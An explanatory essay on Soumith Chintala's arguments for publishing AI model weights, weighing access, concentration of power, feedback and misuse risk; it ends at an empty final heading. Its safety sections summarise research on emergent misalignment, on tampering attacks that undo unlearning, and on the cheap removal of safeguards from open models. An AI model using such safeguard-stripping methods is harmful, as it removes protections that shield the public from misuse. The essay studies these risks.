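# Soumith Chintala's case for open-weight AI models

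## Who is Soumith Chintala, and why did Meta release Llama's weights?

Soumith Chintala is an Indian-American engineer who co-created PyTorch, the free software framework that most AI researchers use to build and train models. He worked at Meta (called Facebook until 2021) from 2014 to November 2025, and during that time the company let anyone download its Llama language models. Since January 2026 he has been chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, founded in 2025. Chintala argues that developers should publish powerful AI models instead of only renting out access to them. He thinks publishing them spreads power, earns trust and keeps AI research open to correction. Critics answer that it also gives dangerous capabilities to people who will abuse them, and that nobody can take a published model back.

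### What it means to publish a model's weights

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, over trillions of words of text, until the model predicts the next word well. The finished weights determine how the model responds to a prompt. The largest version of Llama 2, from 2023, has 70 billion weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an API. They send requests over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and return only the answers. The provider can monitor, cap or charge for requests, refuse a customer, or retire the model.

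People who have a model's weights can run it without a provider. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion weights running on two Apple desktop computers. Together the computers have about a terabyte of memory, or a little over one byte per weight. The model uses only 42 billion of its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the computers can read those weights fast enough for the model to be useful. Meta's testers had the model fix bugs and add features in an iPhone app, and all the work stayed on the two computers.

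People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model however they like, training it further to suit a task or change its behaviour. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they choose which models to offer and can inspect the training data. A hospital that has the weights can adapt a model to its own records without showing those records to anyone. Someone else can train away the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Researchers can study the weights directly, and anyone can pass on a copy.

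This independence also makes a release permanent. A developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks, and those copies work without contacting the developer. TheSequence's *The LLama Effect* recounts that Meta did not openly release the first Llama at first, but within a week someone leaked it on the message board 4chan and thousands of people downloaded it. Stanford University soon released Alpaca, a model built on Llama. A provider that discovers a serious flaw in a closed model can withdraw it from every user at once, but Meta could not do this with Llama.

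Most people don't own the terabyte of memory needed to run a large model, so they often use even open-weight models through a company's API. On the day Meta published Muse Spark Open, seven outside companies already offered it through their own APIs. Their customers still depend on a provider, but they can switch to another one that runs the same model, or run it on their own hardware.

Meta, Chintala and much of the press call such models "open source", a term from ordinary software, where the source is the human-readable code that lets people rebuild and change a program. For a language model, it is unclear whether the source would be the training data, the training code, the weights or all of these. In a March 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust*, Chintala said that "no one even knows what source means for these things" and suggested just saying "open".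 A commenter on LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, argues that the weights are the practical source, because people need them to adapt the model, while training is so expensive and complex that even someone with the original data and code might fail to reproduce it.

That seems right about adapting a model but much less so about understanding one, because releasing the weights does not reveal which texts the model learned from or how its developer selected them. "Open-weight" is therefore the more accurate term for Llama and the other Meta models discussed here.

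Chintala cares less about the legal side of openness than many free-software advocates do. He told Latent Space that a student in India doesn't understand or care about the licence, and that being able to get the technology and use it changes the student's life. He added that licences matter more to companies, because a permissive one can save them from paying a closed provider.

### Chintala's career and the record of his views

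Chintala was a student in India. He grew up without internet access for a while, and at college he had only GPRS, a slow mobile data connection. He told Latent Space that knowledge was "very centralized", and he credits much of where he ended up to the way it gradually spread and reached him for free. He calls his interest in open source irrational and says he would push for it whatever his employer paid him to do.

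Chintala started out in computer vision at New York University with Yann LeCun, then joined Facebook in 2014 and worked in its AI research laboratory, FAIR, which published most of its work and developed PyTorch. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) put PyTorch's adoption in AI at over 90% and recalled a graduate student who approached him at a conference in 2017. The student had struggled with his research for three years, but was ready to graduate after three months with PyTorch. Experiences like this could easily lead someone to believe in giving tools away. But PyTorch is a tool for building models, so its success is weak evidence about the risks of releasing a finished model that can act on its user's instructions.

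Chintala had a small part in Llama. He told Latent Space that he "wasn't too involved" in the first Llama and that he gave the Llama 2 team a reasonable amount of help with infrastructure, the computing systems used to train it. He mostly stayed away from language models, partly because so many people were already working on the same ideas. His account of why Meta released Llama is therefore that of a senior engineer who knew the company's thinking well but didn't make the decision.

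Chintala left Meta on November 17, 2025, according to his announcement on X, quoted in New India Abroad's *Indian American AI pioneer Soumith Chintala to leave Meta*. In his longer farewell post, he wrote that he wanted to do something small again and would have regretted never trying life outside Meta. He then joined Thinking Machines Lab, which released its own open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026.

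Chintala has made his case for openness mostly in conversation, most fully in the 80-minute Latent Space interview. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, hosted him in June 2024, and its *Highlights from #GenNYC* (2024) adds his account of the Llama release in quotations edited for clarity. He also discussed open and closed models on a July 2023 podcast, for which Weights & Biases' *Exploring PyTorch and Open-Source Communities* lists the topics but provides no transcript.

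In a 2023 post on X, Chintala wrote that closed development "rate-limits" people's imaginations and needs, a play on the caps that providers set on how many requests a customer may send. This is his best-known line on the subject, but it survives only secondhand. The Latent Space hosts quote two versions, one about closed AI in general and one about a single company's closed effort. When a host read him the second version, Chintala continued the thought without correcting the quotation, so the gist is probably reliable even if the exact wording is not.

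These statements date from 2023 and 2024. Chintala was then a Meta employee explaining the company's policy, and the models under discussion were far weaker than those of 2026.

### Why Meta gave its models away

Before Llama, Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, together with the logbook of its training run. Chintala says he is proud of that release because nobody had previously published in detail why such models are so hard to train. The first Llama followed in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July 2023. Llama 3 was still in preparation when Chintala spoke to Latent Space in March 2024. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception, according to LLMBase's *Meta Muse Spark Model Launches as Closed-Source AI* (2026).

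Chintala traces the reasons back to the founding of FAIR, when people asked what a social media company could gain from a laboratory that gave away its results. As he tells it, Meta wanted better AI for new features and for moderating what people posted, but the technology was not good enough. He says Meta did not care whether it alone owned an advance, because if publishing its research sped up the whole field, its products would improve sooner, whoever made the next discovery.

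He made a related point when asked why the PyTorch framework supports every manufacturer's chips, answering that Meta sells neither hardware nor cloud computing. It therefore had no product of its own to favour, and it gained time and leverage from having its framework become the industry standard. Chintala did not explicitly extend this reasoning to Llama, but it applies there too. OpenAI sells access to its models, so publishing their weights would undercut its sales, but Meta had no such business in 2023.

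Chintala told Latent Space that the FAIR argument explained Llama's release "to a large extent", though it had become "a bit more nuanced". He did not explain how. Three months later, Lightspeed quoted him as saying that the thinking was the same and that releasing Llama would help researchers understand such models, let other people build new things with them and show the technology's limits. In his farewell post, Chintala thanked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Mike Schroepfer, its former chief technology officer, for believing that open-sourcing is both important in itself and good business. He wrote that the three of them had followed this strategy "without ever having to discuss it".

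I find no reason to doubt the outline of this account, since it explains Meta's decision by self-interest rather than generosity.

The argument fits the first Llama less well. Lightspeed reports that the release came naturally and took little deliberation, but Meta initially held that model back, and a leak made it public. Also, the fact that Meta gains when the field advances doesn't explain why it would publish its best model instead of an older or smaller one.

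Chintala distinguishes this kind of giving from volunteer projects such as Linux, the operating-system kernel that programmers began building in their spare time. He told Latent Space that volunteers do well where companies see no profit and leave a gap. They cannot do what Meta did with Llama, which requires a large company to pay for the computing and staff and then forgo direct revenue from the result. Thousands of volunteers can each write a small piece of a kernel, but somebody has to pay for a training run before there is a model to share. Llama 2 took 3.3 million hours of time on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, or about 378 years on a single chip.

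So the supply of strong open-weight models depends on a few donors and lasts only as long as giving suits them.

### Meta's policy since 2025

Zuckerberg signalled a change in July 2025 with a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) as broadly as possible, but that the technology would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) took this as a hint that Meta might scale back its releases. A little over three months after the letter, Chintala warmly thanked Zuckerberg for backing open source.

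The hint proved accurate in April 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept it closed. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* contrasts it with Llama and notes that only selected users got API access. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta still hoped to open later versions, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised new open models in the Muse family.

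The first of them, Muse Glimmer, arrived on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion weights and runs on a home computer with a single consumer GPU. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that it is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits almost any use. Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day. Its central warning, according to Chan (2026) in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, is that everyone will be worse off if a few companies, governments or individuals control superintelligence. This is closer to Chintala's worry about centralised power than to the FAIR argument about better products. Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg also said Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check releases against them.

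Muse Spark Open, the 816-billion-weight model, followed on 15 October. Meta gave it extra safety training before publishing the weights under its own licence. Lambert (2026) describes the terms in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta before they deploy it in products. Users must also accept a policy on permitted uses, which is enough to mean the model isn't open source in the strict sense. The conditions also apply to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. Lambert expects many people to ignore these conditions and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

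A few days earlier, Meta had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Lambert also thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a retrained Muse Spark 1.2, although version 1.3 was already out. So in late 2026 Meta publishes capable models that are a step behind its best. It also now offers developers API access to its models, and free weights compete with that service in a way they did not when Chintala explained the reasons for releasing Llama.

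## Why does Chintala think open weights spread power and earn trust?

Meta had commercial reasons for releasing Llama, but Chintala's own reasons concern who gets to use and shape AI. He gave four in the March 2024 interview, speaking off the cuff. He cited no studies and left some premises unstated.

### Access for people who cannot pay

Chintala's argument about access starts with a student in India who has no money. The student may be able to try a closed model for free, but, as Chintala told Latent Space, "at some scale I have to pay money", and this student can't pay anything. Published weights are free, so the student can download them and build something. Chintala considers this wide, easy distribution the most valuable thing about openness.

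Running the weights still costs money. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. At two bytes per weight, the median model takes up about 0.8 gigabytes and fits on a phone, while a model of the mean size needs about 42 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. Longpre and colleagues infer that a few well-equipped users have moved to huge models while most developers' computing power has grown modestly. That is plausible, but the median probably exaggerates the gap, because nearly 30% of the 2025 downloads in their sample of popular models were models for sorting or indexing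 text and images, which people often want to be small.

Open weights also let outsiders reduce the cost of running a model. They can quantize it, storing each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory, usually with some loss of quality. At four bits per weight, the 20.8-billion-weight model shrinks to about 10 gigabytes. Only the provider can quantize a closed model. Quantized models made up 12% of downloads in 2025, up from 4% a year earlier. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

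So the argument works well for small models, but to use the largest ones, the student still has to pay one of the companies that run them. In his farewell post, Chintala wrote that the barrier to entry he had wanted to lower was "almost gone", but he was writing about PyTorch, and learning to use a free framework takes far less hardware than running a large model.

### Control by two or three companies

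Chintala argues that whoever controls access to a model decides who may use it and for what. If all the best models are closed, "just two or three providers" make these decisions, and he thinks such centralised power is hard to trust. When developers publish weights, other people can decide for themselves. He told Latent Space that people already used open models in ways that Silicon Valley's political norms would not allow, and he granted that some of these uses were bad.

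In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, gives an example of such control. He recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski is most bothered that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. Researchers with a model's weights on their own computers would not have needed to object.

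Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, doubt that weights alone give outsiders much power. Programmers can copy the source code of open-source software and develop it in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the core of its operating systems on free software from Berkeley. Someone with Llama 2's weights could fine-tune the model but could not have used them to build Llama 3, because Meta did not release the training data. Nobel and colleagues compare this to having a cake without the recipe. Llama 3.2's licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which kept the model from the rivals best able to compete with Meta.

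They are right that Llama's users depended on Meta for the next Llama, but a competitor doesn't have to build on Llama. Two of the first Llama's authors left Meta and started Mistral, a French AI company. The Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Qwen together received 14% of downloads of models from the year to August 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Such companies needed skilled people, chips and money, which downloading a model doesn't provide.

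The download records allow a rough test of whether power has spread. Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of each developer's market share. The index is 1 if one developer has the whole market and 0.1 if ten developers have equal shares. It fell steeply after 2022 and rose again in 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. Much of their share went to unaffiliated individuals and online communities, many of whom were adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion. Then DeepSeek and Qwen grew, and China's share of the latest year's downloads reached 17%, slightly above that of the United States.

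This only partly supports Chintala, because the index compares open models with each other. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research finding that closed models had 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers.

Open models can spread widely, but they still depend on a few rich donors for funding, and Meta's later retreat showed how quickly a donor can become less generous. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, suggests that Chinese industrial policy probably funds part of the current supply, but admits that this is partly speculation. Some Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the outputs of closed ones, in which case the closed companies unwillingly paid for part of their competitors'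 development.

The supply of open models is less fragile when several companies release them. Chinese laboratories kept publishing strong models after Meta became more selective, and nobody lost the Llama models they had already downloaded. But if a few Chinese companies with state support replaced a few American ones, that would do little to decentralise power.

Chintala's old mentor Yann LeCun has a project called Tapestry that might reduce this dependence. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun described it as a bottom-up collaboration among people who know how to train models. They would pool resources to build a shared model, which any company, government or charity could then fine-tune for the people it serves. LeCun acknowledges that getting everybody to work together is a problem.

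Konwinski wants a research commons, a shared institution that would give scientists computing power and state-of-the-art models so they need not join a private laboratory. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. He accepts that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories, which spend billions of dollars on a new model. But he hopes tighter budgets would push researchers towards ideas those laboratories overlook.

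Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" because he takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. This makes his proposal quite different from Chintala's. A commons could let researchers work on powerful models without publishing every model's weights, but that would do little for Chintala's student. It does address the cost of training, which Chintala leaves to companies that find it worthwhile to give models away. Konwinski doesn't put a total price on the commons or explain who would decide which models it publishes, and both would matter a great deal.

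### Trust and upbringing

Chintala told Latent Space that people's views on whether open models are less safe depend largely on where they grew up. He said that those raised in a society they could trust tend to favour closed models, while those who grew up assuming their government was corrupt tend to favour open ones. He warned that this might be controversial and said he firmly favoured open models.

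This explanation could be true, and a survey could test it, but Chintala offered it as an impression. Even if true, it only explains why people hold their views. Somebody raised under a corrupt government may well know more about how institutions fail, but the evidence is the failures themselves, which people from anywhere can examine. If a trusting childhood is a reason to discount the case for closed models, a distrustful one is also a reason to discount Chintala's. The explanation also doesn't answer the safety objection he was discussing.

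Distrust of officials isn't clearly a reason to favour open weights, either. People who expect officials to be corrupt should also expect those officials to download the weights, and no provider could then cut them off.

A better argument, close to Chintala's, is that people with the weights have to take less on trust. A model on their own computer doesn't change until they change it, so nobody can quietly make its answers worse. They still can't check how the developer made it. In *Trust Issues in AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier suggests that models from outside the corporate world may be more trustworthy when they are "truly open". Llama is much less open than one of his examples, BLOOM, which a research collaboration built in 2022 with freely licensed data and code on public computers.

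Developers have also been disclosing less. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% by 2025. Schneier also cites SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages that Singapore's government built, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone who distrusts governments for the reasons Chintala gave.

### Feedback from all of humanity

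Developers use people's ratings of model answers to train models to give answers people prefer. Chintala reasons that an AI aligned with humanity therefore needs feedback from all humans, who can only give it if they have access to the technology. As a New Yorker, he found Silicon Valley to be a bubble where friends chat about Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures for capturing a star's energy. He doubts that people in such a bubble will make the best decisions for everyone else. He has the same doubt about research behind closed doors, where scientists can end up believing their own claims.

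But closed companies can also collect feedback from all over the world, and when Chintala spoke they were much better at it. His case for open weights therefore also depends on the claim that people should be able to act on their own feedback instead of leaving that to a company. His current employer, Thinking Machines, makes this claim in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 statement that Chintala did not sign. The company argues that a single place where developers set AI's values, however well run, "becomes a locus of power to be captured". It wants people to train their own values into the weights, because a prompt changes how a model sounds but not its deeper habits. It would rather have many models that disagree than one that averages everybody's preferences. The company sells tools for customising models, so it stands to gain if others agree.

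Even broad feedback doesn't settle whose preferences a model should follow. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and 60% of raters prefer a secular reply to one that appeals to the user's faith. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a strength *s* and puts the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B at *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)), so the strengths here would be in the ratio 60 to 40. If developers then train a model to give the reply with the greatest strength, everyone gets the secular one, including the 40% who wanted the other. Ten times as many ratings would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

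The example prompt comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Meta. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, mentions several ways to handle such conflicts. Developers can adapt the model to each person or region, combine preferences by a rule as in an election, or make the model's answers reflect the spread of opinion in the population. Each method gives a different result from the same ratings, so someone has to choose among them. Open weights let different groups choose differently. I think this is the strongest part of Chintala's argument, though it means giving up on one AI aligned with all of humanity.

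Zhang and colleagues also found a problem with the ratings themselves. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts. The answers were written to express different values. People in every country varied widely in how traditional or secular they liked the answers to be, and in whether they favoured self-expression or security. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 leading models, some open and some commercial. In English, the models nearly always leaned towards secular, self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

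Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they asked a single model for four answers representing diverse values. So developers who added more raters, from India or anywhere else, would miss many of those raters' values unless they also varied the answers. The open models also had the same leaning as the commercial ones, which counts against the idea that publishing weights produces diversity by itself.

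### A shared store for feedback

Chintala told Latent Space that open source "always has a coordination problem", and that a company with more resources which controls the whole product will simply coordinate better. A closed provider runs both the app and the model, so when users rate an answer, the rating goes straight to the people training the next version. Open models reach people through many separate apps, most of which had no rating buttons in early 2024. He guessed that all open models together got perhaps nearly as much use as OpenAI's GPT, but that the feedback reaching their developers amounted to less than 1% of that use. His proposed remedy has four steps:

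1. Someone, perhaps Hugging Face, pays for a central log to which any app can send a piece of text with a positive or negative rating.
2. The organisers write the code for rating buttons and offer it to the makers of free apps. They also ask companies that run open models inside closed apps to add a button, since it costs them almost nothing.
3. Researchers filter the log. Chintala expects spam, including from advertisers trying to slip their products into the next model.
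4. Developers train open models on the ratings that survive.

He thought that even the hundred most popular apps would supply enough data to give open models a real chance against OpenAI, though probably not against Google, which already had Android, Chrome and Gmail. Filtering the ratings takes more care than he suggested, because whoever removes the low-quality ones has to decide what counts as quality and could easily discard unusual opinions along with the spam. A thumbs-down also doesn't show which answer the user wanted instead.

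A few months later, *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presented a browser extension that does part of this. It records a user's conversations on several chat sites and lets the user rate them. It waits 24 hours before uploading anything so that the user can delete anything private, and then a program removes names, addresses and phone numbers. This avoids having to persuade every app maker, but every user has to install the extension. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported that it still had few users. Their collection contained over 2.3 million conversations, but it included several large datasets that other people had gathered.

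The French government has made more progress with a single website, compar:IA, where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, and that about 89% of the prompts were in French. Visitors don't need an account, and the site publishes the data after filtering out every conversation that seems to contain personal information, about 5% of the total.

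This is a real gain for French, which is scarce in other public collections, but the voters choose to take part, and Termignon and colleagues think schools may be over-represented. One of the podcast's hosts had made a similar point to Chintala, that people who visit a special website to give feedback don't represent ordinary users. Chintala agreed that such sites capture only a small part of how people use models, so he wanted feedback buttons in the apps themselves.

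Training is also harder than he assumed in his plan. Of the 104 models on compar:IA, 29 are proprietary. Developers may use answers from those models, and from some open-weight ones, only for analysis and evaluation, so they can't use many of the French votes directly to train the next open model.

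## Do open weights make AI safer or easier to misuse?

Chintala also thinks openness improves research. He told Latent Space that AI researchers increasingly shared their work between 2010 and about 2017, but that OpenAI and others stopped once large language models took off. He feared this would leave scientists in their own bubble. He also credited wide distribution with a kind of "non-falsifiability", presumably meaning falsifiability, since outsiders who can try out a result can also show that it is wrong.

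### Two methods Chintala credits to open models

Chintala named LoRA and DPO as examples of what openness produces, saying "I think" both times. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training a small number of extra ones. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely, without first training a second model to score answers.

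LoRA greatly reduces the computing needed to fine-tune a model. If one layer is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million numbers, LoRA leaves those weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. It trains only the 65,536 numbers in the thin grids, one for every 256 in the original.

Chintala was wrong about where LoRA came from. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published it in June 2021, 20 months before the first Llama. The largest model they adapted was GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Chintala was closer to right about DPO. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published it in May 2023 after testing it on fairly small models that anyone could download.

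Chintala granted that closed laboratories might already have had such methods internally, but said this would not "advance humanity in any way". LoRA is a good example of why publication matters, because people with a single GPU now use a method that Microsoft tested on GPT-3. Microsoft gave them a paper and some code, but they could never download GPT-3 itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* traces today's AI to researchers who shared their work, including the transformer, the design behind most language models. Both examples support sharing methods. A company could share all its methods and still keep its weights, so the case for open weights has to rest on something that outsiders can learn only from the weights.

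### What researchers learn from weights

The claim that open weights help safety and security research comes from people other than Chintala. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* (2024) describes open models as playing an essential role in safety research and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in July 2026 that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

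Chintala's employer, Thinking Machines, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that people only understand how shallow models' refusal training is because researchers could study open weights directly.

Research on emergent misalignment is a useful test of this claim. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that some then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, did so about 20% of the time on selected questions. The researchers had fine-tuned it through OpenAI's paid service, so they didn't need public weights to discover the problem.

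To explain the effect, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained downloadable models from three families on narrow sets of bad advice, for example about medicine. They produced the effect in a model with only 500 million weights, and in a larger one by training a single LoRA adapter of the smallest possible width. Because so few numbers changed, they could look for the point in training when the misalignment appeared. In a companion paper, they used access to the models' internals, which an ordinary API doesn't provide, to find a pattern of activity associated with the bad behaviour. Removing the pattern also suppressed the behaviour in models that had learned it from different data.

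A second 2025 study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, examined ways of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Zora Che and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of attack that used only prompts and six that altered the model. Further training undid the best forgetting methods within 16 steps. The success of the attacks that altered the model also gave a cautious estimate of how well new prompt attacks would work. An inspector who can only send prompts may therefore overestimate a model's safety.

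Outsiders learn important things from weights, but that doesn't mean everyone should have them. A developer could let selected researchers study a model on the developer's computers, which Thinking Machines proposes as one stage before release. But the developer then chooses who examines its model and can leave out hostile researchers, which is how Chintala's bubble forms. Findings about small open models also may not hold for the largest models. Turner's smallest model had less than a thousandth as many weights as Muse Spark Open.

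### Why weights are not like source code

Supporters of open weights often appeal to the record of open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published in July, argues that open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Few people dispute this about software. Even Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind an AI safety bill that open-source groups opposed, called open sourcing "a critical driver of innovation and security", in a passage that Mozilla (2024) quoted to him.

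For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, sat in public code for two years before researchers found it in 2014. Openness did not guarantee that anybody would notice the flaw, but once researchers did, programmers could identify the faulty lines, add a check on the length of a request and publish a corrected version. Website owners hurried to install it because their own data was leaking.

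Nobody can read through a model's 816 billion weights and find the ones that make it explain how to build a weapon. Researchers have to test the model's behaviour or look for patterns in its internal activity, and they can't be sure they have found every problem. They usually fix the problems they find with more training, which can also change other behaviour.

Getting people to install the repair is harder still, because someone who uses a model to attack others has no reason to switch to a version that refuses to help. Many people also run old software, but mostly through neglect, and they are usually the ones who suffer. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

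The comparison works better for flaws that hurt the model's own users. If a model writes insecure code or gives bad medical advice, a hospital that runs it will want the fix, and outside researchers can help find the problem. Public scrutiny can also reveal the danger of deliberate misuse, but it may not give anyone a way to remove that danger.

### Misuse without a provider

When criminals use a closed model, the provider may notice. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified victims, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, there would have been no accounts to ban and perhaps no report.

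It also makes good statistics on the misuse of open models unlikely. Reported cases come disproportionately from companies that monitor their customers, so a low number of reported cases involving open models is weak evidence that these models are harmless.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress how cheaply people can remove an open model's safeguards. They point to thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. These numbers are proof that the safeguards don't last, but not that the models have done much harm, since many people who download them may just be tired of refusals.

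The evidence about what models could do for an attacker is much stronger. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic first gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare their defences. A developer that publishes weights on the first day gives attackers and defenders the model at the same time.

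Some critics want developers to answer for what others do with their models. Wiener's California bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that the July 2024 version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm, even from versions that other people had fine-tuned. Meta can't control what strangers do to Llama, so it might have been able to comply only by keeping the weights private. Legislators later softened the standard to "reasonable care", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Yann LeCun signed an *Open Letter* asking for the veto, but Chintala is not among its 228 signatories.

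Understanding AI compares the duty to requiring truck manufacturers to certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb. This objection is fair when the harm is ordinary crime, but much less persuasive if a modified model could help someone start a pandemic.

### How much risk a release adds

Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and other AI models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues therefore argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the danger of a release should be measured by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do.

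Their framework begins with a specific threat, such as criminals using a model to write fraudulent emails. The analyst works out how much of this harm happens without open models and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, stop it. The analyst then gives evidence that open models make the harm worse and estimates how easily defenders could adapt. The analyst also has to state the assumptions and uncertainties, so that people who disagree can see where.

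Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the existing research skipped some of these steps and offered too little evidence to settle the question. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The first judgement was reasonable in early 2024, but Mythos Preview has made it out of date. The framework allows for this by requiring fresh evidence for each new model, but the case shows how quickly a finding of low risk can become outdated.

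It is hard to choose the right baseline for judging the risk of an open release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and compared the results with other models. Özcan and colleagues recount that the company concluded gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. But a criminal who uses a closed model has to get past its provider's monitoring, so treating everything a closed model can do as already available to criminals makes an open release look safer than it is.

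Comparing a new model only with other open models avoids this mistake but creates another. Özcan and colleagues call the baseline a moving target, and DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests. If each developer accepts a model that is 5% more dangerous than the last, the danger grows by 63% after ten releases (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Every developer could truthfully say that it had added little, so someone also has to track the total increase.

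### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how long defenders have to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, estimates the gap at about six months and predicts it will stay there, but cites no data. Özcan and colleagues had earlier put open models about 15% behind in performance, which doesn't translate directly into time. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has since come close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Closed models probably lead by some months, but the gap may vary a lot between skills.

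Whether six months is enough depends on the threat. A software company can often fix a flaw within days or weeks of learning about it, although many customers take much longer to install the fix. Six months might help very little against a biological threat, since developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes years.

Astral Codex Ten nevertheless opposes spending political effort on restrictions now. It argues that AI will make attacks somewhat worse before it makes them catastrophic, and that governments will react strongly to the first serious case. It notes that the median bioterrorist incident by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. It admits that the argument's main weakness is that such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Another problem is that a ban passed after the first attack would stop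 new releases, but attackers would keep every model they had already downloaded.

### The July 2026 dispute

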